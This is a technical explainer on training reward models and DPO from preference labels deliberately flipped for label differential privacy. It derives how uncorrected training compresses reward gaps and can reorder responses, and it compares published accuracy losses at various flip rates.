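# Learning reward models from deliberately flipped preference labels

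## Why preference labels are flipped on purpose, and what recovery means

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores an AI system's outputs, giving higher scores to those people are expected to prefer. Developers train it on preference labels, which record which of two responses to a prompt a person preferred, and then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one variant, a randomizing step flips each label with a fixed, known probability before the reward model is trained, so some votes for the first response are recorded as votes for the second. This is done mainly for privacy, so that someone who reads the data or probes the finished model cannot be sure what any one person chose.

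Training on flipped labels could teach a reward model the wrong preferences. But the developer knows the probability of a flip, so the errors have a known form, and statisticians have been correcting errors of this form since the 1960s. It is less clear whether the same correction works for reward models, because a reward model has to learn much more than a single percentage.

The *clean label* is the label as the person gave it. The *flipped label* is whatever comes out of the randomizing step, whether or not the step in fact reversed it. The probability of a reversal is the *flip rate*, q, and it always lies below one half. (Many papers write ε for it, a letter that privacy researchers use for a different quantity.)

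### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A training record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting these records. Developers draw prompts from an existing collection, have a language model write two responses to each, and ask a person to pick one. The label records only which response the person picked, and the reward model is trained on these labels to give responses numerical scores.

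It does so with the help of an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Call the difference between the two responses' rewards the reward gap, z. The assumption is that a person prefers the first response with probability

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%; negative gaps give the mirror image. Disagreement is therefore normal under this model. At a gap of 1, about 27 clean labels in 100 will favour the response with the lower reward, and none of them need be a mistake.

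Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each record, the developer computes the log loss, −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other), and the training algorithm lowers the average. The loss is about 0.05 if the preferred response's reward is 3 higher than the other's, and about 3.05 if it is 3 lower. Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 73 choose the first response. The average loss is then lowest when σ(z) = 0.73, where z is the first response's reward minus the second's, so the gap is almost exactly 1. The size of the gap depends on the share of labels each response receives, and randomly flipping labels changes those shares.

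Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. Even a perfect set of clean labels can therefore determine only the gaps between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. It cannot determine the zero point of the scale, or whether a response to one prompt deserves a higher score than a response to another.

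The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The language model that best meets this objective has a simple formula, which Rafailov and colleagues solve for the reward. A response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The full reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. DPO puts this difference into the same log loss as before. It therefore learns a reward, and flipped labels affect it through the same formula.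 DPO datasets usually store the label as the order of the two responses, preferred one first, so flipping a label means swapping them.

### Randomized response, from surveys to preference labels

The standard procedure for flipping labels is much older than language models. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed it as a way to get honest answers to survey questions that people prefer to dodge. Everyone in a population belongs to group A or group B, and the interviewer wants to know the proportion in A. Out of the interviewer's sight, each interviewee spins a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise, then reports only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer can't tell whether a "yes" came from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or a member of B whose spinner landed on B.

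The proportion is still there to find. If π is the true share of group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), and the interviewer solves for π:

π = (share of "yes" − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

With p = 0.75 and 40% answering "yes", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30%. Warner showed that this estimate is right on average and how much precision is lost. Estimating a true share of one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 direct answers, if everyone is truthful, and about 400 answers using a spinner with p = 0.75. At p = 0.5, the answers carry no information about the true share.

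Near the end of the paper, Warner mentions a mathematically equivalent version, which later researchers adopted. The spinner points to "true" or "false", and the interviewee answers truthfully or falsely to match. For a preference label, the person picks a response, and a random draw then keeps the pick with probability 1 − q or reverses it with probability q. Only the result goes into the dataset, and nobody records the draw.

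Warner wanted to estimate a single proportion from hundreds of answers, but a reward model has to estimate a probability for every pair of responses, often from a single label per pair. One flipped label isn't enough to solve for the clean share, so any correction has to work across the whole dataset, through the training loss.

### What the privacy guarantee says

A preference can reveal a lot about the person who gives it. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that choosing a response to a politically charged or ethically sensitive prompt may expose the annotator's beliefs or group membership. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) give the example of investment advisers whose ratings of AI-written recommendations hint at their own strategies and appetite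 for risk. For *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a language model on regional averages from the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as religion and gender equality. They found that an attacker had a high probability of identifying the region a given record came from.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, quantifies this kind of protection. It requires that changing one person's record barely change the probability of anything an outsider might observe. Label differential privacy applies this requirement only to labels and treats the prompts and responses as public. In the version that matters most here, a procedure satisfies it with privacy budget ε if changing one label in a dataset never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε. A smaller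 ε means stronger protection. Some procedures satisfy only a looser version, which adds a small allowance δ to the bound, but randomized response doesn't need this allowance. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) applied the label-only guarantee to neural networks and proved that protecting labels alone is easier than protecting inputs as well.

The link between ε and the flip rate takes two lines. Suppose the dataset shows a vote for the first response. If the person really chose the first, this happens with probability 1 − q; if they chose the second, with probability q. The guarantee caps the ratio of the two at e^ε. Flipping no more than necessary means meeting the cap exactly:

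(1 − q) / q = e^ε, and therefore q = 1 / (e^ε + 1).

| Privacy budget ε | Flip rate q | Highest confidence an observer can reach, starting from 50–50 | Cap on an attacker's advantage, 1 − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 95% | 0.91 |

The third column follows from a result in Jiang and colleagues. Seeing the output can multiply or divide an observer's odds about one label by at most e^ε, whatever they believed beforehand. At ε = 1, someone with no idea what a person chose can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 3, they can become 95% sure, which is weak protection for a single sensitive answer, but only one label in 21 is false.

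The guarantee holds whatever the developer does with the flipped labels, including any amount of training, as long as no later step goes back to the clean ones. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) states this condition explicitly. Budgets add up when a procedure reuses a clean label, so a developer who flipped each label afresh on five passes through the data, at ε = 1 each time, would guarantee only ε = 5. Flipping each label once and reusing the result keeps the guarantee at ε = 1.

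### What it leaves exposed

Even a tiny ε does not stop an attacker from guessing labels correctly. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, anybody can tell which one the annotator preferred, however many labels are flipped. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, studied this in image and advertising data. One image classifier trained with label privacy at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, still gave the right label for about 87% of its own training images. Its accuracy on images outside the training set was almost the same, which suggests that it learned what the pictures show rather than memorizing individual labels. They proved that no privacy budget above zero can cap an attacker's accuracy. Label privacy does cap the attacker's *advantage*, meaning the gain in accuracy over the best possible guess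 from public information alone. The cap is 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which equals 1 − 2q for randomized response.

Flipping preference labels does not protect the prompts and responses. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a user who mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about a change of medication. Hiding which answer this user preferred would do little to protect their privacy. Cho and Sun conclude that label privacy suits hired annotators, who judge text from elsewhere, but not end users whose own conversations become training data. Jiang and colleagues accept the same limit. Their example is a summarization dataset built from public Reddit posts, where only the annotator's choice is private.

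The guarantee covers one label at a time, but an annotator may give many. Zhang and colleagues show that if randomized response is to protect all m labels from one annotator within a total budget ε, each label can have a budget of only ε/m. With ε = 1 and ten labels, the flip rate rises from 0.269 to 0.475, close to a coin toss. Annotators commonly label far more than ten pairs, so a per-label budget protects them much less than it seems to.

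### Who sees the clean labels

Label privacy comes in two forms, depending on whom the annotator has to trust. In the *local* model, each label is randomized before the developer receives it, so the developer never holds a clean label. In the *central* model, a trusted party collects the clean labels and promises only that whatever it releases, such as a trained reward model, satisfies the guarantee. Warner's spinner belongs to the local model, although the term came decades later. *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning* (2018) traces the term to 2011 work by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues. The approach is used commercially for other kinds of data. According to MacStories' *Apple Is Using Differential Privacy to Improve Apple Intelligence*, Apple asks participating devices whether they have seen a particular text fragment, and a device may send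 back either the true signal or a randomly selected one.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that a local guarantee implies a central one, but not the reverse. In the central model, a trusted party can leave the labels alone and add noise at a later stage, where a given ε reduces accuracy less. Zhang and colleagues do this to protect whole users, adding noise to training updates computed from the average over each user's labels. Weng and colleagues cite a proof that any local procedure for a two-way label amounts to randomized response followed by further processing, so no other local scheme can let more information through at the same ε. Developers who want privacy without a trusted party therefore have to flip labels and collect extra ones to compensate.

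### Flips for research

Researchers also flip labels for reasons other than privacy. Some reverse a set fraction of labels to test how well a training method works with a known kind of bad data. Others flip labels to make simulated annotators behave more like people.

The best-known example of the latter is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used commercial language models to simulate paid annotators. GPT-4's labels, from one fixed prompt, agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). But the labels were too consistent, so *AlpacaFarm* used a pool of 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and reversed the resulting training labels 25% of the time. Although the flips weren't meant to protect privacy, they are equivalent to Warner's spinner at p = 0.75, or a privacy budget of 1.1.

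The added variability reproduced overoptimization, a pattern seen with human labels in which pushing a language model towards ever higher reward scores improves its responses for a while and then makes them worse. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce it. In a further comparison, the effect was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips, though it also seemed to occur with the flips alone. However, when human judges compared the results with an older OpenAI model, the language model trained on the noisy simulated labels won only 43% of the time, against 50% for one trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels and 44% for the model both had started from. The seven-point gap reflects the mixed pool of annotators as well as the flips, so it does not measure the effect of the flips alone.

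Dubois and colleagues left the flips out of evaluation, reasoning that uniform noise does not change how models rank. Flipping labels at q = 0.25 turns a true win rate of 60% into 55% and one of 80% into 65%. The model with the higher win rate still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 10.

### Deliberate flips are not human error

The humans in that study agreed 66% of the time without any deliberate flipping, because people differ in taste, get tired and misread. When developers flip labels deliberately, they know the flip rate, and it is the same for every pair, regardless of the text or the labeler. Human mistakes may be more frequent on hard prompts or with careless annotators, and nobody knows their rate. Weng and colleagues treat the two separately in their mathematics, with one term for the privacy flip and another for corruption that occurs before or after it. Their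 results for the flip alone apply equally to random flips that researchers make for any other reason.

The goal of recovery is to reproduce the *intended ordering*, which is the ranking of responses that the clean labels imply, including any mistakes in those labels. For example, Dubois and colleagues observed that their crowdworkers tended to prefer longer responses. A reward model that learned the same preference from flipped labels would have recovered the intended ordering, whether or not longer responses are better. Errors already in the clean labels become a separate problem when they interfere with the correction for the deliberate flips.

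### Three levels of recovery

Recovery can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. In the weakest sense, a model recovers the *direction* of each compared pair, which means it gives the higher reward to the response that clean labels would favour on average. Most published accuracy figures for reward models measure something close to this.

The next thing to recover is the *ranking* of all responses to a prompt, including pairs that no one compared. Suppose annotators compared response A with B and A with C, and preferred A both times. A model can get both comparisons right and still rank B and C in the wrong order. Ranking matters to a developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

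The most demanding level of recovery is getting the size of the reward gaps right. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a model scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The model gets every direction and the ranking right, but each gap is half what it should be. This doesn't affect which response is picked as the best, but it does affect a language model trained on the scores, because the training objective weighs reward against drift from the reference model. In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues use, the best model multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). With β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7.4, and a gap of 1 by about 2.7. Halving all the gaps has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who knew about it could compensate by lowering β. But no single value of β can compensate if large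 and small gaps shrink by different proportions.

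## What a reward model learns when the flips are ignored

In *uncorrected training*, a developer trains on flipped labels with the ordinary log loss, as though people had given those labels. This shrinks large and small reward gaps by different proportions. It is the default because a flipped dataset has the same format as a clean one, so standard training code runs on it unchanged. For one pair of responses, a short calculation gives the effect. With three or more, the effect also depends on which pairs the annotators compared, and a worse response can end up with a higher reward than a better one.

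Assume for now that every compared pair has unlimited labels, so that chance plays no part and only the distortion from the flips remains.

### One pair of responses

A clean label favours the first response with probability σ(z), where z is the true reward gap. A flipped label favours it in two cases: the person chose the first response and the randomizing step kept the choice, or the person chose the second and the step reversed it. Adding the two gives

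P' = (1 − q)σ(z) + q(1 − σ(z)) = q + (1 − 2q)σ(z).

Chowdhury and colleagues use this formula for reward models, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses it for DPO. Subtracting one half from both sides gives P' − ½ = (1 − 2q)(σ(z) − ½), so every preference moves towards 50%, and strong preferences move furthest. At q = 0.1, a 55% preference becomes 54%, while a 95% preference becomes 86%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states the same result as an error in the trained DPO model's predictions, equal to 2q times the distance between the clean preference and one half.

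The reward model has to turn this percentage into a gap. Uncorrected training settles on the gap z' for which σ(z') = P', so

z' = log[(q + (1 − 2q)σ(z)) / (1 − q − (1 − 2q)σ(z))].

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − σ(z) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

z' = log[((1 − q)e^z + q) / (q·e^z + 1 − q)].

For any q below one half, the learned gap z' has the same sign as the true gap z. If z is positive, σ(z) is above one half, so P' is too, and z' is positive. Near zero, z' as a function of z has slope 1 − 2q, so small gaps shrink by roughly that factor. When z is large, the terms with e^z dominate and z' approaches a ceiling of log((1 − q)/q).

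| True gap z | z' at q = 0.1 | z' at q = 0.25 | z' at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

When randomized response flips labels with probability q, a reward model trained without accounting for the flips can learn a reward gap of at most ε, the privacy budget, because (1 − q)/q = e^ε. If a developer promises ε = 1 and ignores the flips, the learned gap for any single pair cannot exceed 1, however obvious the preference.

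The log loss produces the ceiling because it gives more weight to labels that the model considers unlikely. During training, each label changes the gap in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to that label. Suppose q is 0.1 and the model's gap equals the true gap of 6. After flipping, about 90% of labels favour the better response. The model already gives these labels a probability of 0.9975, so each raises the gap by only 0.0025 units. The other 10% each lower it by 0.9975 units. The total downward change is about 46 times the total upward change, so the gap falls until the two balance at 2.18. Liang and colleagues point to this weighting in DPO and warn that it may amplify the effect of wrong labels.

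Chowdhury and colleagues prove that when labels are flipped with probability q, the log-odds z' of the resulting label are at most 1 − q times the clean log-odds z, which equal the true reward gap. The curve of z' against z gives a tighter limit. Its slope is 1 − 2q at zero and decreases as z grows, so z' is at most (1 − 2q)z when z is positive. At q = 0.4, this limits z' to 20% of the true gap, while the published bound allows 60%.

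These changes carry over to the language model. With β = 1, a true gap of 6 should multiply the odds between two responses by 403, but after uncorrected training at q = 0.1 it multiplies them by only 8.8. For a true gap of 1, the multiplier falls much less, from 2.7 to 2.2. Lowering β to 0.78 would restore the effect of the gap of 1, but restoring the effect of the gap of 6 would require lowering β to 0.36.

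### Shrunken gaps do not add up

Flips shrink the gaps between responses and also make those gaps inconsistent with one another. A reward model gives each response one number, so the gap between the best and worst of three responses must equal the gap from best to middle plus the gap from middle to worst. The shrunken gaps don't add up this way.

Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, prove that labels which followed a Bradley–Terry model before randomized response no longer follow one afterwards. Their example has three items with scores spaced log 2 apart and a flip rate of one third. Before the flips, each item beats the next one down with probability 2/3, and the top item beats the bottom one with probability 4/5. After the flips, these probabilities become 5/9 and 3/5. Under a Bradley–Terry model, 5/9 implies a score gap of log(5/4),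 or 0.223, between adjacent items, so the top and bottom items should be 0.446 apart. But 3/5 implies that they are log(3/2), or 0.405, apart, so no set of three scores can match all three probabilities.

Because the curve for z' flattens as z grows, shrinking a large gap always gives less than shrinking each of the smaller gaps that make it up and adding the results. The reward model therefore scores a response lower when its lead comes from one lopsided comparison than when the same lead is built up through several closer ones.

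This also limits the result from Liang and colleagues. Their formula for what the optimal DPO model predicts about any pair is exact if the model can fit each pair separately. But DPO's implicit rewards have to add up across pairs, so the formula cannot hold for all three pairs in the example from Xu and colleagues, where the best fit is a compromise between them.

### How a better response can fall behind

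The following example shows how bad the compromise can be. The rewards are invented and the results are calculated from them, so the example proves that uncorrected training can reverse a ranking but doesn't show how often this happens.

Four responses to one prompt have true rewards A = 6, B = 5.9, C = 3 and D = 0. The flip rate is 0.1. Annotators compare only three pairs (A with D, B with C, and C with D). With clean labels, these comparisons would determine every reward exactly, relative to D.

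On flipped labels, the fit also matches each comparison exactly, because three pairs that form a chain can't contradict each other. The gap between A and D shrinks from its true value of 6 to 2.18, the gap between C and D from 3 to 1.83, and the gap between B and C from 2.9 to 1.80. Setting D to 0 puts C at 1.83, A at 2.18 and B at 3.63, so B now leads A by 1.45.

A is compared only with D, and that comparison can add at most 2.20 to A's learned reward. B's learned reward depends on two comparisons, each with its own ceiling, so it could reach 4.39. A would stay behind B even if A's true reward were raised to 100. With these three comparisons, B overtakes A whenever B's true reward is above about 3.43, so the two need not be nearly tied. With the original rewards, a flip rate of about 0.0003, or three labels in 10,000, is enough to put B ahead, because almost everyone prefers A to D and a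 few contrary labels greatly change the log-odds of such a lopsided pair.

Asking annotators to compare A and B directly doesn't correct the ranking if they compare that pair only as often as each of the others. The flipped labels for the pair correctly favour A, by 52.0% to 48.0%. But the four comparisons now form a loop, and no set of rewards fits all of them exactly, so training spreads the error across the loop. The fit puts A at 2.84 and B at 2.95, so B still leads by about 0.11, and the model predicts that only 47.3% of flipped labels will favour A. For A to draw level, annotators need to compare A with B about two and a half times as often as each other pair.

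| Pairs compared, in equal numbers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 6 | 5.9 | 3 | 0 |
| A–D, B–C, C–D | 2.18 | 3.63 | 1.83 | 0 |
| A–D, B–C, C–D, A–B | 2.84 | 2.95 | 1.49 | 0 |
| All six pairs | 2.79 | 2.72 | 1.25 | 0 |

The table also shows that the ceiling of 2.20 applies only to a pair fitted on its own. When the model fits several comparisons at once, the gap between two responses can exceed it.

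### Equal comparisons restore the order

In the last row, annotators compare all six pairs equally often, and A ranks first again. Uncorrected training always ranks the responses in the same order as training on clean labels when there are unlimited labels, all pairs are compared equally often, and each response has its own reward.

To prove it, take n responses and let P_ij be the probability that a clean label favours response i over response j. Let W_i be the sum of P_ij over the other n − 1 responses, which is the number of wins i can expect from one comparison with each of them. The flips replace each P_ij with q + (1 − 2q)P_ij, so the expected wins become

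W'_i = (n − 1)q + (1 − 2q)W_i.

The flips scale every response's expected wins by the same positive factor and shift them by the same amount, so the order cannot change. In the example, the expected wins go from 2.48, 2.42, 1.05 and 0.05 to 2.28, 2.24, 1.14 and 0.34.

It remains to show that the fitted rewards follow the order of expected wins. The average log loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every reward is zero. Writing r_i for the fitted reward of response i, this condition is

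Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = W'_i.

In other words, the fitted model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as the labels show. Now add σ(r_i − r_i), which is one half, to both sides. The left side becomes f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all n responses. This function is the same whichever response i is, and it rises with t. So one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has more expected wins. The same argument applies to clean labels, whose fit follows the order of W_i, and the two orders are the same. If the clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that is also the order of the true rewards. ∎

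Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the condition on wins in the second half of this proof to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. They call a response's average chance of beating the others its Borda score, after a voting rule. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives a deeper reason for the role of wins. It describes Bradley–Terry as the only statistical model of paired comparisons in which the number of wins carries all the information about the scores. Flipping labels at random shifts and rescales the win counts, which is harmless when all responses have faced the same opponents. When A has faced only the weakest opponent and B has faced a stronger one, the same change distorts what their win counts imply about their scores.

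Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any case in which both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution, so annotators can compare some pairs more often than others. Flips still turn a Borda score S into q + (1 − 2q)S, which preserves the order. Sampling two responses independently from one language model meets this condition, but always comparing a new model's answers with an old model's, or choosing pairs based on the results of earlier comparisons, generally does not.

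Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, derive the same ordering in a different way. They study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as which annotator gave the label. The random draw in randomized response is an example, and it affects each label as if a fraction q of annotators preferred the opposite of everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on uniformly chosen pairs orders responses by Borda score whatever the hidden context is, with or without a penalty on the squared rewards. The result for flipped labels therefore also holds with this penalty.

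The theorem guarantees only the order that the same method would learn from clean labels, which may not be the order a developer wants. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option c has a value of 2 for everyone. A majority prefers a to each of the others, and a also has the highest average value. But b has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of people prefer it to c. Training on clean labels therefore already puts b first, and flipping 10% of the labels keeps it there, with scores of 0.58 for b and 0.55 for a.

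*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that when preferences depart from the model, a Bradley–Terry ranking can reverse two competitors whose Borda scores differ by a constant amount, even if every pair meets. This seems to contradict the theorem above, which rules out such reversals for the maximum-likelihood fit used in reward modelling when all pairs meet equally often. The reversal must therefore depend on a different way of computing the ranking. The paper also notes that when some pairs are missing, Borda and Bradley–Terry rankings may disagree even if the model is correct.

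The theorem also weakens a warning from Xu and colleagues that releasing labels from plain randomized response will lead to significant errors in later rankings. In their set-up, each user answers each pair with the same probability, so with enough users, the numbers of comparisons per pair become nearly equal and the uncorrected ranking is right. The sizes of the gaps between items, which they also set out to estimate, are still wrong.

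### The right order with the wrong gaps

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same choice of best response. That holds for picking the best of several responses, but a language model's expected reward is an average, and comparisons of averages can change with the size of the rewards even when the order of the responses stays the same.

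The last row of the table shows the difference. Suppose one language model always gives response C and another gives A 48% of the time and D otherwise. Their true average rewards are 3 and 2.88, so the first model is better. Under the fitted rewards, the averages are 1.25 and 1.34, so the second looks better. This happens because the fit shrinks the gap between C and D, which the second model loses when it gives D, more than it shrinks the gap between A and C, which the second model gains when it gives A.

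Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that other departures from the Bradley–Terry model can cause a similar reversal. They construct an example with four responses in two groups, where the log-odds of the true preferences favour one group but the fitted rewards are higher on average in the other. The example involves no random flips, so it shows that average rewards can be unreliable under other kinds of model error too.

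Gap sizes also depend on which other responses the annotators saw. On clean labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and B is 0.1 whatever else is in the comparison set. At q = 0.1, uncorrected training gives a gap of 0.08 if annotators compare only A and B, and 0.06 if the set also includes C and D and all pairs are equally common. So two developers with the same flip rate and annotators but different sets of responses can get different gaps for the same pair.

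### Comparisons in real training data

Both the four-response example and the theorem give every response its own reward and an unlimited supply of labels. But Sun and colleagues observe that in real preference data, each response typically appears in just one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 labels. No chain of comparisons then links one pair of responses to another. The neural network links them instead, by giving similar rewards to similar text.

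The example still applies if A, B, C and D stand for kinds of response. If a reward model gives the same reward to all responses of the same kind, and the data contain many comparisons of A with D, many of B with C and many of C with D, the arithmetic is unchanged, even if no individual response appears twice. The theorem extends to kinds of response in the same way, provided annotators compare the kinds evenly.

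The theorem no longer applies to a real network, which falls somewhere in between because its rewards depend on many overlapping features. The proof needs the slope of the loss to be zero with respect to each reward, but when rewards share parameters, the slope is zero only with respect to the parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases without flips in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and every annotator prefers one response to another, yet the fitted model ranks them the other way round. If the order can be wrong even when clean labels are unanimous, nothing guarantees that flipped labels will lead to the same order as clean ones.

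Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for imperfect annotators, but it gives only limited assurance when labels are flipped at a fixed rate q. It requires annotators' accuracy to start at one half for tied responses and rise with the reward gap. Flipped labels meet this condition, with accuracy rising from one half towards 1 − q. But the guarantee also requires the trained model to agree with nearly all the labels it sees, and no model can agree with more than a share 1 − q of flipped labels on average. Given this limit, the guarantee covers at most a third of cases at q = 0.1 and gives no assurance once q reaches 0.15.

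Their advice on collecting labels would also need reconsidering if the developer ignores flips. They recommend comparing responses to different prompts, partly because such pairs tend to have larger reward gaps, which annotators judge more accurately. But training without correcting for the flips compresses larger gaps the most.

With a single label per pair, a very flexible network could also memorize the labels. It would then push the reward gap for every pair, including the flipped ones, as far as it could in the recorded direction, and neither the shrinkage formula nor the ceiling would describe the result. The formulas apply to the extent that a model averages over many similar comparisons. How closely trained networks follow them is an empirical question, but the log-odds in the data are biased before training begins. This is why Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan replace the log loss with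 one whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels.

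## Measured effects of ignored flips on reward models and policies

Several research groups have flipped preference labels at random, trained on them without correction and tested the results on clean labels. In most of these experiments, accuracy fell by only a few points at flip rates of 20% or 30%, and some researchers concluded that reward models tolerate random flips well. The few who also looked at reward gaps found that these changed much more than accuracy did.

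### How far accuracy falls

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, ran the broadest test, using four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. Reward models trained on this data reached 79% to 95% of the accuracy of those trained on clean labels, and Shen and colleagues called all four datasets extremely noise invariant.

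That percentage of accuracy kept makes the models look better than they are, because random guessing also gets half the pairs right. Suppose a reward model trained on clean labels is right on 70% of pairs. Random guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. A model that keeps 79% is right on about 55% of pairs and has lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 95% is right on 66.5% of pairs and has lost less than a fifth of that advantage.

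The lowest figure came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The chat version kept 93% on the same data. Its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, presumably with the labels intact, which may be why the flips did less damage.

The choice of dataset matters even more in *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. The model was tested on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, accuracy fell from 83.9% with no flips to 69.4% at 20% and 60.6% at 40%. With HH-RLHF, it fell only from 66.5% to 65.8% and then 64.4%, so the curated dataset gave the worse model when 40% of labels were flipped.

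In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some labels with random ones instead of flipping them. They used the HelpSteer2 dataset, whose annotators had graded each pair of responses on a seven-level scale from much worse to much better. With half the grades replaced, the RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on the data fell from 0.843 to 0.757.

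Replacing a share of two-way labels at random is equivalent to flipping half that share, because a random label is wrong half the time. Replacing half the labels therefore gives a flip rate of 25%. On the seven-level scale, replacing half the grades makes about 21% favour the other response and turns 7% into ties, which is roughly equivalent to the same flip rate.

This experiment is limited evidence about uncorrected training because Afsharrad and colleagues used a loss designed for graded labels instead of the ordinary log loss, and because the scores for single categories vary erratically. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619 with half the grades replaced, then rose to 0.724 with three quarters replaced. More noise can't have improved accuracy, so differences of a few points between settings may be due to chance.

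DPO gives similar results. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports the accuracy of the implicit reward after DPO training of Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on HH-RLHF. It was 63.3% with clean labels, 62.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 57.0% at 40%. (Flips that depended on the length of the responses did far more harm.)

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), with the ordinary log loss for one pass through the data. Wu ran each DeBERTa setting with five random seeds and each Gemma setting with three, and kept the original labels on the 8,552 test pairs.

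The table gives the points of accuracy lost in these experiments. For Afsharrad and colleagues, it uses the equivalent flip rate.

| Experiment | Clean accuracy (%) | Lost at 10–13% flips | At 20–25% | At 30% | At 38–40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu: DeBERTa, HH-RLHF | about 67 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | – | 17.4 |
| *Learning Where It Matters*: DPO, HH-RLHF | 63.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.3 | – |
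| Zhang, Jing and colleagues: HH-RLHF, its own test pairs | 68.1 | – | 1.6 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues: UltraFeedback, its own test pairs | 72.6 | – | 5.3 | – | 10.0 | – |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues: Skywork, RewardBench | 83.9 | – | 14.4 | – | 23.3 | – |
| Afsharrad and colleagues: HelpSteer2, RewardBench | 84.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 | – | 12.1 | 31.1 |

Reward models that start out more accurate lose more accuracy when training ignores the flips. Much of their reputation for robustness to flipped labels comes from the small drops in accuracy on HH-RLHF, where the models were right on only about two thirds of pairs before any labels were flipped.

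### How far the gaps shrink

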